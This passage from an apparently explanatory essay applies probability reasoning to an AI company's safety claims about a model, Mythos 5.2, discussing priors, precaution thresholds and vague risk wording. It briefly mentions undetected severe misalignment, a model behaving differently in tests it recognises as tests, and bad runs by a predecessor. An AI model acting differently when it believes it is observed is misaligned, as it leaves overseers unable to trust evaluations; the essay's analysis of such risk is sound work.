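But many decisions don't need an exact answer. For Anthropic's rating, belief ranged from 81% to 98%, so the probability of danger was between about 2% and 19%. The office sorting newsletters has a threshold of 20%, so it can skip the check anywhere in that range. The company making payments should require approval across almost all of it, since only the most favourable inputs bring the danger just below 2%. Either extreme would also require every guess to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely.

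If the threshold for taking a precaution were 7%, it would fall inside the range and close to the middle estimate, so the calculation couldn't settle whether the company should take the precaution. The company could look for a cheaper one or ask Anthropic for the missing comparison of how the model behaves in tests it recognises as tests and in those it doesn't.

Describing risks in words instead of numbers still involves guesswork. In its August risk report, Anthropic called severe, widespread misalignment that it had failed to notice "very unlikely", and said that catastrophic harm from it was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 10% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 4% chance of catastrophe. Another might take them to mean 2% and 70%, which leaves 0.6%. If a precaution were called for whenever the chance of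 catastrophe exceeded 2%, only the first reader would take it, and the two might never discover why they disagreed.

### Could it justify any starting view?

For all three claims, the answer depended most on the prior. This gives critics a stronger objection, which is that two people can follow the same procedure and reach very different conclusions. Someone who starts out 99% sure that Mythos 5.2 is safe ends at 99.3% after hearing Anthropic's rating, while someone who starts at 50% ends at 61%.

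At an h of 0.75, no claim can have a ratio above 4, so a reader who starts out 90% confident can't become more than 97% confident on Anthropic's word alone. The rating by itself is also not a reason to become less confident.

Any other inputs a reader chooses have to fit the record. A reader who sets Anthropic's h at zero should explain why the company disclosed three break-ins that nobody else had noticed, and one who sets it at 0.99 should explain why the system card left out how test awareness changed the model's behaviour. Writing down the inputs before reading the claim also helps, as does applying the same standards to a rival company's claim.

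A determined person can still choose a convenient prior, but this method makes the choice visible, so others can challenge it. The reader who ended at 61% and the one who ended at 99.3% would both reject a ban whose line was 40%, though the first only narrowly. They would still disagree about paying for human approval at a line of 2%. To resolve that, they would have to argue about their priors, such as how much they can infer from nine bad runs by Mythos 5 about its successor.
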